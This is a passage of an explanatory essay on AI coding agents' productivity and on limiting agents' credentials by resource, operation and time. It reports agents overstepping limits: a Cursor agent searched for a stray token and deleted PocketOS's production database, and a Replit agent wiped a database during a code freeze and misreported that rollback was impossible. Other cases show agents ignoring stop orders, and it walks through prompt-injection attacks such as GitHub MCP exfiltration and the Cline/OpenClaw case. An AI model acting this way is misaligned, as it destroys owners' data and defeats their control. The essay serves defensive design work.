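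Not all of this was due to AI. The study's preferred estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% as soon as developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates that were not significant at the usual 5% level. The study compares using AI tools with not using them, so it can't separate the value of letting AI act from the value of its advice.

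The evidence on review is clearer. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The employee in the 100-minute task doubled her checking, but at this company people checked much of the code less, and part of the gain in output depended on that.

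He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term measures can miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The cost of the tools also reduces an employer's gain. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

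The gain also depends on the kind of system. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Review has become thinner at other organizations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers, and counts the comments that human reviewers leave per thousand lines of changed code. The rate fell for every type of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI.

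### Work other than programming

Programming is unusually well suited to agents that carry out the work, because a computer can test the result and developers can usually reverse a change. There is much less evidence from other kinds of work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tested agents in simulated customer service for a telecom company. The agent either controlled all the tools or had to explain to a simulated customer how to use some of them. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide the customer.

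This fits the idea that some work goes undone when an adviser leaves it to the user, but the customers were simulated. Broader credentials would also not always help. A company may be unable to remotely correct faulty settings on a customer's phone, whatever access it gives its agent. For agents that maintain servers and networks, there seem to be no published trials comparing a read-only version with one that can make changes.

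The software figures don't apply directly to the shop's refunds either. Issuing a refund takes an employee a minute or two, and most of the work is judging the complaint. By the same arithmetic as in the 100-minute task, an agent that issued the refund itself would save her very little time. The customer would benefit more, since someone who writes at two in the morning would get her $80 back immediately instead of waiting for an employee to start work.

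### Can an advisory system stay advisory?

People argued about whether AI should advise or act long before language models could use tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned of the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* sets out his argument. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't try to maximize any goal of its own. It shows the driver a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a much more powerful AI could work the same way, by calculating the best action and displaying it instead of carrying it out.

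Some readers replied that telling a taxi driver to go to the airport is more useful than looking up the route, because the passenger doesn't have to drive. Gwern Branwen developed this reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that systems that can act would be more useful because they don't wait for a human at each step. He also argued that acting would make them more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments and data can learn more than one limited to what people give it.

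The measurements support Branwen on the second point more than Karnofsky's picture would suggest. Google Maps can finish its calculation before anybody drives, but a coding agent often finds the answer by running code and reading the error. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some tasks were solved only by people whose assistant could do that. Branwen's argument from usefulness also has support, since supervised agents added far more pull requests than autocomplete did, and Anthropic now requires fewer approvals by default. But the advantage is much smaller in released software, where human work still limits output. Competitive pressure to let agents act should therefore be strongest in jobs where a person isn't needed again a few steps later.

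The autonomous agents in Demirer and colleagues' study write and test code in their own workspace, then submit a pull request that a developer can merge or reject. They act freely on a copy of the product but only recommend changes to the real one, which is a version of Karnofsky's idea that he didn't describe. Much of the measured gain in programming is therefore available without giving agents permission to change the live system.

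In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a newer case for systems that don't act. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data with theories and answer questions with stated uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm.

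Productivity studies help estimate what users of such a system would give up, though they can't test whether it would be safer. Users would lose little when the work is mostly deciding, as in the task with 80 minutes of deciding, and a lot when it consists of running things and fixing what breaks. Research involves both. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what coding agents produced in 2026, while their use for writing code, giving technical help and monitoring experiments grew. A Scientist AI that was good at choosing hypotheses would help with a part of research for which OpenAI's staff still make little use of agents, but a person or another agent would have to run the experiments.

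## How broad credentials turn errors and attacks into damage

A service carries out a request that comes with a valid credential, even if the agent has misread its task or been tricked. The broader the credential, the more a single wrong step can destroy. One example is the deletion of a small company's live database in April 2026, which both the company and its hosting provider described in published accounts.

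### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live production database that the company's customers rely on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the events a little over a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its side in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

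The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. A credential there didn't match what the system expected. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

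A different control would have interrupted the sequence at each step:

| What happened | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent met a mismatched credential and chose deletion as the fix | A runtime that pauses the task and calls a person when a credential fails |
| It searched unrelated files and found a token | A workspace that holds only the task's files and no stored tokens |
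| The token for managing domains covered the whole account | A token that permits only changes to domains |
| One API request ordered the deletion | A confirmation that goes to a person by a route the agent can't use |
| Railway carried out the deletion at once | A waiting period before a deletion becomes final, which Railway has since added to its API |
| The backups disappeared along with the volume | A second copy elsewhere, under a credential the agent can't reach |

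Any of the first five would have saved the database, and the last would have preserved the data even if the database was lost. The third is the most informative, because with a token limited to domains, the agent could have made the same bad decision and searched the same files, but the worst result would have been some broken web addresses.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and separate OAuth permissions for outside apps. He concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. But Crane needed a limit on what the token could do, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where it works. If the domains belonged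 to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database.

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this. In what Crane calls a confession, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents may try to appease the user. The reply is therefore weak evidence of what led to the deletion. It is better evidence of the agent's instructions, since Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published ones and his own. One of them prohibited destructive commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume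 isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, though a careful employee would have understood the intention.

### Was the data lost?

The accounts of the recovery conflict mostly because they describe different days. When Crane wrote his post, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. It was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars whose reservations were no longer in the system. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

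On April 27 Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces that post and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* also reports it. Techzine, however, wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, which fits Crane's first post but contradicts his later one. Because Railway's statements support the later post, the database was almost certainly recovered.

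Accounts of what happened to the backups differ. Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Hoodline (2026) reports that Railway told ABC News its engineers had used off-site disaster backups, which the company keeps whether or not customers set up their own. These accounts can all be true if Railway held a recent copy that PocketOS could not see or access.

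PocketOS had little reason to count on that copy. Another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume on April 13 and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The later recovery doesn't make the deletion reversible, because for more than a day nobody could tell Crane whether recovery would work or how long it would take. The recovery also came too late for the Saturday customers.

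### Mistakes, overreach and attacks

The customer who deleted the wrong volume made an honest error, because they meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one. An agent makes the same kind of error when the shop asks it to refund one of two identical $80 payments and it refunds a payment from someone else's order. The PocketOS agent also made this kind of error when it guessed what its deletion would affect, but it had already overreached, because deleting anything was outside its task.

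Abdelwahab argues that agents are more prone to this than people, because a person running a command knows its purpose and what "production" means for the business, whereas an agent works from an interpretation that can drift. He adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, but an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in this view, since its API had treated agents and people alike. Still, PocketOS's agent did respond to an obstacle by looking for more power.

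Prompt injection can make an agent cause damage even when it hasn't misunderstood its user, because the agent follows an attacker's instructions instead. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a single injected prompt. The attack used the first agent's permissions to install a second agent, OpenClaw, on thousands of computers. OpenClaw had full access to these systems, and their owners had never agreed to install it.

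Someone who steals an agent's credential can do damage without deceiving the agent. The token at PocketOS was long-lived and stored in an ordinary file, so an intruder who copied that file could have deleted the database just as quickly. An agent can also use systems that other people have left open, even if it has no credential for them. In July 2026, a rogue agent used an address that a customer of the cloud company Modal had published, which let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Willison (2026), said that nobody had broken the company's own isolation.

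Broad credentials lead to larger losses when an agent is attacked than when it makes an honest mistake. In an invented example, a shop's administrator key permits 50 operations. Misusing 49 of them does no lasting harm, but the other pays out the shop's whole $200,000 balance to any account the caller names. If a mistaken agent chose an operation at random, each mistake would cost the shop $4,000 on average. An attacker who controlled the agent would choose the payout and take the full $200,000. Real mistakes may cost more than the $4,000 average because they aren't random, and an agent that has run into trouble may favor the more powerful operations.

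### "Confirm before acting"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

Her request, like a refund limit written into the shop's instructions, could influence the model but couldn't make the service refuse a deletion that the credential permitted. Her order to stop was also only text, and it arrived when the agent was already partway through a series of tool calls. If she had given the agent a credential that allowed only reading and labeling messages, the service would have rejected the first deletion whatever the model did. To stop an agent that already has the wider permission, the owner has to end the program or revoke the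 credential, and by then the agent may have done some of the damage.

In a similar case in 2025, according to Vanlightly, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, although he had told it not to touch anything. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. The agent was wrong about both what it was allowed to do and whether he could undo the deletion, so its owner shouldn't rely on it to judge which actions are safe.

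A limit in the agent's own software is stronger than an instruction, but it can also fail. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which the agent acknowledged a user's typed order to run nothing, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how Cursor enforced the mode. Placing the limit at the service avoids this risk, because a bug in Cursor can't widen the permissions of a token that Railway itself checks.

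### Permissions that are dangerous together

An owner who reviews permissions one at a time can approve each for good reasons and still end up with a dangerous combination. In June 2025, Simon Willison called the best-known one the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) stress in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that the danger comes from the combination and can't be seen in any single tool call. They cite an attack in which instructions in a public code repository led an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

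An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three parts:

| Missing from the agent | What stops the theft |
|---|---|
| Private data | A hidden instruction can make the agent send messages, but it has nothing confidential to send |
| Untrusted content | The attacker has no text through which to reach the agent |
| An outward channel | A hidden instruction can make the agent open confidential records, but they stay where they are |

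The shop's support agent has to read and answer strangers' messages, and each answer is an outward channel to whoever wrote the message. Two of the three parts therefore come with the job, and the shop can limit only the third, access to private data. The agent needs to look up orders, but the shop can restrict the lookup tool to the orders of the customer who is writing, so that a hidden request for the full customer list returns nothing. This check has to use a verified login, because if the agent accepts whatever email address the message gives, an attacker can type in someone else's.

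Taking a permission away again doesn't always break the combination. Suppose an agent reads the customer list at 9:00 and loses access to it at 9:05. It opens a message with a hidden instruction at 9:10 and gains permission to send email at 9:15. It never holds all three permissions at once, yet it can send out the list, because the names are still in its conversation. Parkinson and colleagues deal with this by making the properties "sticky". They write U for untrusted input, S for sensitive data and X for a channel that leads outside or changes something, and they record the set of properties the agent has had since its session began. In the example the set grows like this:

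{S} → {S, U} → {S, U, X}

Under their rule, which follows Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", the system must refuse the third step even if some permissions have expired in the meantime. The record resets only when the agent's session ends and its context is discarded. This is an approximation, because it assumes nothing from the old session survives in the agent's memory or stored files, and it can't track data the agent has already passed to someone else.

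The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent without it can still do serious harm. As far as anyone has reported, no attacker was involved at PocketOS. The agent had permission to search files and to contact Railway's API. Both permissions are ordinary for a coding agent, but combined with the token in the file, they let it delete a database.

### Harm from reading

The deletion at PocketOS began with reading, which owners often treat as safe. An agent's access is read-only in practice only if the material it reads contains no usable credentials, or if the agent cannot send a request that uses them.

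An agent may do damage just by reading data. *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and collected far more of the computer's settings than it needed. Across ten sessions it leaked live production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system. An owner can replace a leaked password but has to find every program that uses it. A leak of a customer's home address or medical history is permanent because no one can replace that information, even though every record in the database remains intact.

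An agent can also leak information by reading. When it opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the server, so an attacker can tell it to open a page on the attacker's server with a customer's name added to the address. The server then receives the name, even though the agent has only looked something up. Whether a tool counts as an outward channel therefore depends on where its requests go, not on a label such as "search" or "fetch".

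### How common excess authority is

People gave programs too much access long before AI agents. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 code repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically after some event, for instance to test the code each time a developer submits a change. The researchers argue that most workflows only need to read the code and publish the result, but 99.8% of those studied also had permission to change the code.

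The figure is so high because GitHub granted write access by default, even to workflows triggered by something as minor as a comment. Hardly anyone changed the setting, and the figure doesn't measure how many owners would have chosen write access if GitHub had asked them. GitLab, a competing service, did not let workflows change code by default. The unneeded access mattered because outsiders could influence many of the workflows. Anyone who proposed a change to a project could trigger 23.7% of the workflows and have them run code from the project, which an attacker could exploit to run their own code. And 97% of the repositories ran at least one add-on whose creator GitHub had not verified.

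The study covered conventional scripts in 2022 and measured their permissions, but it did not count the harm that followed. Help Net Security's *Most GitHub Actions workflows are insecure in some way* summarizes a later survey by the company Legit Security, which also found that most of these add-ons had excessive permissions or risky dependencies. Across cloud services, Microsoft reported in 2023 that people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Unused permissions tend to stay in place until something goes wrong because nobody notices them, and an agent that inherits one may be the first to try it.

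Unlike a fixed script, an agent chooses its own tools, so it may use a more powerful one than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this. In one of its examples, an agent answering a question about a calendar can use either a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios of this sort in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. Two AI models and then human experts checked that every tool was sufficient for the task by itself, so that a model couldn't need the more powerful ones. The lower-privilege tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with permissions. The agent had up to five turns in which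 to try again, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent picked a tool t_h while some sufficient tool t_l that it had not yet ruled out had a lower privilege level:

p(t_l) < p(t_h)

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Better models seem to help a lot, but even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the lowest rate, did it in 7.1% of the scenarios about infrastructure, the kind of work PocketOS's agent was doing.

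Tool failures made the behavior much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. About nine in ten of its over-privileged choices therefore followed a fault, and a test in which every tool works would have missed them.

The percentages don't measure how often agents misuse their access in ordinary work, because the tools were simulated and the researchers deliberately made the lower-privilege ones fail. The researchers also knew that each of those tools was sufficient, while the agent had to judge this from descriptions. An engineer who has seen two connections fail might also reasonably try a different method. The agent had access to all six tools, so it broke no rule by choosing a powerful one unless it had instructions to avoid it.

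Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios. Adding each tool's privilege level to its description lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model with the largest drop. Irrelevant details in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the information about privilege. On most models, though, the added information mainly delayed the switch to over-privileged tools until the models had tried the standard ones.

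Giving the agent the privilege levels and telling it to use the least privilege prevented the switch altogether more often. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In almost half of the scenarios, it still either used a powerful tool or left the task undone. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues' result is a good reason to label tools clearly, but it doesn't justify handing an agent powerful ones that it doesn't need.

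### Incidents without a denominator

News reports and incident databases record what went wrong, but nobody counts the sessions in which an agent had permission to delete a database and did not, so the rate of such deletions can't be calculated from these records. Twenty recorded deletions in a year would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents with that permission ran 20,000 sessions, but one in a million if they ran 20 million.

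A growing list of incidents can therefore reflect more use, more press attention or more dangerous agents. Striking cases spread most widely, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes another, the alleged loss of 48,000 files in 103 seconds. After Crane's post spread, the programmer Herb Sutter asked his blog's readers in *Poll* whether they had seen AI agents do harm. Readers with an incident to report are more likely to answer such a question, and even an accurate share of readers who had seen harm would not give the rate of harm per task.

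Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point suggested to ITPro that many more go unreported, but he gave no number, and his employer sells protection against them.

The records can also be wrong about individual cases. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's April 27 entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Crane announced the recovery that day. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page groups three reports under one event, so counting reports would count PocketOS as three incidents.

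Such records also cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace, because human errors may get less attention. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on April 13 also lost a production database, eleven days before PocketOS did, but that deletion led only to a support thread with one reply.

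## Limiting credentials by resource, operation and time

PocketOS's token had no limit on operations. Operations are one of several things an owner can limit before an agent starts work. The table shows five limits the shop could put on its refund agent.

| Limit | Example | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Payments in the web store, not the wholesale business | A mistake in one business spreading to the other |
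| Operation | Looking up and refunding payments | Payouts, changed settings, new keys |
| Amount and rate | At most $100 per refund and ten refunds an hour | A large loss before anybody notices |
| Recipient | Only the card that made the payment | Refunds to a thief's card |
| Lifetime | One hour | Use of a copied token next week |

Limits on amount, rate and time multiply. If m is the largest refund, r the number of refunds per hour and t the hours until the token expires or someone revokes it, the most the shop can lose through refunds is

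m × r × t

With the limits in the table, the maximum possible loss is $100 × 10 × 1, or $1,000. If the token lasted a week and nobody noticed the misuse, the maximum would be $168,000. This calculation assumes that all refunds share a single counter. Two tokens with separate counters would double the possible loss.

Keys and OAuth scopes rarely cover amounts or recipients, so the shop will often have to enforce those limits itself.

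### A token for summarizing issues

GitHub's older and newer tokens show how much these limits matter. Suppose a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server and asks it to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. If the repository is public, strangers can post issues there. The task needs two read-only tools. But if the developer uses a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository she can access, according to Parkinson and colleagues.

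In one worked example, the user can reach 50 repositories, and the task requires two combinations of tool and repository. If every tool worked in every repository, the agent would have about 2,000 such combinations, 800 of which could change something.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an attacker could use an agent's excess access. The researchers posted a malicious issue in a public repository, and an agent that read it leaked data from the user's private repositories. The attack used prompt injection, not a bug in the server, and the agent could reach the private code because it used the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Carefully approving each action would also stop the attack, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability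 in GitHub MCP*.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fine-grained token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented the leak. Such a token limits both the resource and the operation, and either limit would have stopped this particular attack:

| Token | Can the agent read private code? | Can it publish the code on GitHub? | Can it fix a failing build next? |
|---|---|---|---|
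| Classic, "repo" scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only, every repository | Yes | No, though another tool might send it out | No |
| Read and write, one public repository | No | It has none to publish | Yes |
| Read-only, one public repository | No | No | No |

A developer might keep the third token permanently because it would work for both tasks, but a hidden instruction in an issue could then make the agent change the project's public code, which other people may download and run. It is safer to use the read-only token for summaries and a different one for the build.

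GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens as an alternative to classic tokens, which give access to everything the user can reach and may never expire. GitHub removes tokens left unused for a year, according to *Managing your personal access tokens*, but an agent that runs every day would keep its token in use.

### How long a token should last

GitHub also issues tokens to GitHub Apps, which are programs with permissions of their own. These tokens expire after one hour, and the owner can limit them to specific repositories and operations.

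Parkinson and colleagues propose making more powerful permissions expire sooner. Each permission has a weight w for its power and lasts at most L / w minutes. With L set to 60 and weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, the agent can read for an hour, write for 20 minutes and administer for just under seven. The weights are a matter of judgment. In their simulated build repair, the agent first reads the code to diagnose the failure, then requests write access and gives it back six minutes later. If it had requested 20 minutes of both read and write access at the start, it would have held write access more than three times as long. The example assumes that the agent cooperates, but write access would expire even if the agent never gave it back.

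Short lifetimes protect well against forgotten and stolen tokens. The token the agent found at PocketOS was left over from an earlier job, and would probably have expired by then if it had lasted only an hour. But an agent with a fresh token and the same powers could still have done the same damage in nine seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that owners forbid actions whose misuse nobody can undo, or require approval for each one.

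Renewal can also let an agent keep its access after a short-lived credential expires. Under OAuth, a program may receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. If the agent's software has one, a stolen access token still expires after an hour, but the agent keeps its access until someone revokes the refresh token.

### Acting as the user or as itself

An agent that uses its owner's account can do everything she can, and its actions may be indistinguishable from hers in the service's logs. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a documented purpose. The owner can then suspend the agent without locking herself out. If several agents share a secret, stopping one of them requires replacing the secret for all the others.

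A separate identity doesn't guarantee narrower access. The shop's agent serves every customer, so its account may be able to look up every order. If a customer asks about someone else's order, the database sees a request from an agent with permission to read it, although the customer has no such permission. This is the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues argue that the service must consider the whole chain of people and programs behind a request. For a request made on a person's behalf, the permitted actions should be

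what the person may do ∩ what the company allows its agents to do ∩ what this task covers

The symbol ∩ means an action has to be in all three sets. If a manager can refund up to $500 but the shop limits its agents to $100, an agent working for her can refund at most $100.

The same rule applies when one agent delegates to another, so authority should never grow from one step to the next. If the refund agent asks a sub-agent to read a courier's note, the sub-agent needs no refund permission. Without that permission, a hidden instruction in the note can't make it issue a refund. The instruction might still reach the refund agent in the sub-agent's report, so the shop should treat the report as untrusted too.

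Some tokens enforce this shrinking mathematically. A macaroon, a type of token published in 2014, starts with a signature that the service computes from its secret key K and the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", by computing a new signature from the old one:

s₀ = H(K, identifier), s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

H is a keyed hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on the restriction and s₁ but keeps s₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, but it would need s₀ to remove "read only", and it can't work out s₀ from s₁. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check each restriction.

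Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that gives agents macaroon tokens and selects their scope by how well it matches the task's meaning. The cryptography prevents a sub-agent from widening the scope of the token it receives, but the original scope may already be too broad.

Withdrawing authority can be more complicated than granting it. In VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, an agent that several people share keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains. Someone who withdraws her own grant therefore can't assume the agent has lost access.

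### Keeping the secret away from the model

In some designs, an intermediary program holds the credential for the agent, so the model never receives it and can't reveal it. For example, the agent sends the intermediary a request to refund $80 on a particular payment. The intermediary checks the request, forwards it to the payment company with the credential attached, and returns the result.

In SUDP, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardized description of the operation, and the intermediary carries out only the operation that matches it. If an employee approves a refund of $80, the agent can't use her approval to refund $800.

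This arrangement would have kept passwords out of the coding sessions that Udinmwen examined. But an attacker who controls the agent can still request anything the intermediary allows, so the intermediary needs limits as narrow as a good token's.

The separation is weaker when everything runs on one computer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers communicating locally with the agent's software should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The setup instructions for GitHub's server show how to keep the token in a settings file, which an agent with access to that computer's files could read.

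### Where to put the check

A limit works only if some program checks it on every route to the resource. The shop could check a refund at four points:

| Point of the check | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Shows the agent the refund tool but not the payout tool | Misuse of the refund tool |
| Call | Allows a refund only while a complaint is open | A refund of the wrong amount |
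| Argument | Rejects an amount above $100 | The number of another customer's payment |
| Resource | Confirms that the payment belongs to the customer who is writing | A false complaint about her own order |

GitHub's MCP server reads the scopes of a classic token and hides tools the token doesn't allow (GitHub, 2026). If it can't read the scopes, it shows every tool and logs a warning, according to Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of the server's documentation. GitHub still refuses operations outside the token's scope, so showing every tool doesn't expand the agent's access.

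Checks further down the table need more information. ToolFence, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang cover, checks where a sensitive argument came from, so the shop could accept a payment number from its own records but reject one copied from a customer's message. Another system, ZTAC, identifies the object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches that object when it runs. The second check matters because a file name can point to a different file by then.

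A check on tool calls also misses anything the agent does by another route, such as through a script that contacts the service directly. AgentBound therefore confines the whole MCP server process, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests. Microsoft recommends that every service in the chain check permissions again instead of trusting the program that called it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Because of the lethal trifecta, some limits have to apply to combinations of permissions. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025 and the basis of Parkinson and colleagues' "sticky" record, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. The rule leaves three possible designs for the GitHub assistant:

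- It reads strangers' issues and private code, but only reports to the developer and can't publish or change anything.
- It reads and answers public issues, but has no access to private code.
- It edits private code at the developer's request, but doesn't read anything that strangers have written.

Unlike the trifecta, the rule counts any ability to change things, so it also covers a hidden instruction to delete data. But it is designed to guard against attackers, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the agent at PocketOS.

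The rule also depends on correct labels. If someone mislabels a tool as unable to communicate externally, the system may permit all three properties together. Under a strict reading, the shop's support agent may not work alone unless someone decides that a customer's orders aren't sensitive data when that customer is the one writing.

This limit makes some legitimate work impossible in a single session. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public repository after the session has read untrusted text. Starting a new session doesn't help if it needs the same three properties. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the material before a separate session publishes it.

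### Tracking where data goes

Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks individual pieces of data instead of restricting the whole session. A well-known example for agents is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025).

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The second extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

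If the developer asks for a summary of issues, the program fetches the issues, summarizes them and shows her the result. A malicious issue can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that opens private repositories, because the first model wrote the program before any model read the issue. If the program needs to send data, the policy can still block a recipient who isn't allowed to see it.

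On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. The loss in a real job could be much larger or smaller, depending on how often what the agent reads determines its next step. A program written in advance can summarize issues, but it can't "do whatever the client asks in her latest email", because the steps aren't known until the email is read.

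### What MCP and cloud platforms support

The MCP specification of July 28, 2026 makes authorization optional. For remote servers that use it, each token must be issued for one particular server, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. The server also must not pass the agent's token on to another service. A malicious calendar server therefore can't use the token it receives to open the user's files on another MCP server that follows these rules.

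The specification also describes how an agent's software can start with little access and ask for more. A server that receives a call outside the token's scope should reply with the scopes the call needs. The software can then ask for a new token, usually with the user's consent, and try again. But each server defines its own scopes, and Zhou and Zhang describe the specification's scopes as coarse-grained. The specification doesn't require servers to offer a refund limit or a list of permitted recipients.

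The Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap of August 2026 says that authorization is still designed for a person who approves access in a browser. The protocol's developers plan a standard way for servers to recognize an agent's own identity and for agents to delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. They are also finalizing tokens that work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching secret key, so a copied token would be useless by itself. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which lets an organization decide centrally which MCP servers its employees can use, is already stable, according to the MCP blog.

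The large cloud platforms had tools for narrowing access before AI agents came into use. Amazon Web Services (AWS) classifies each action as listing, reading, tagging, writing or managing permissions. Its permissions boundaries set a maximum that an account can't exceed even if someone later gives it a broader role, and its Access Analyzer finds unused permissions. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management can grant a powerful role for a limited time. Microsoft similarly advises giving agents a minimal permanent role, adding permissions temporarily for a particular workflow and automatically returning to the minimum afterwards.

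### Where narrow credentials fail

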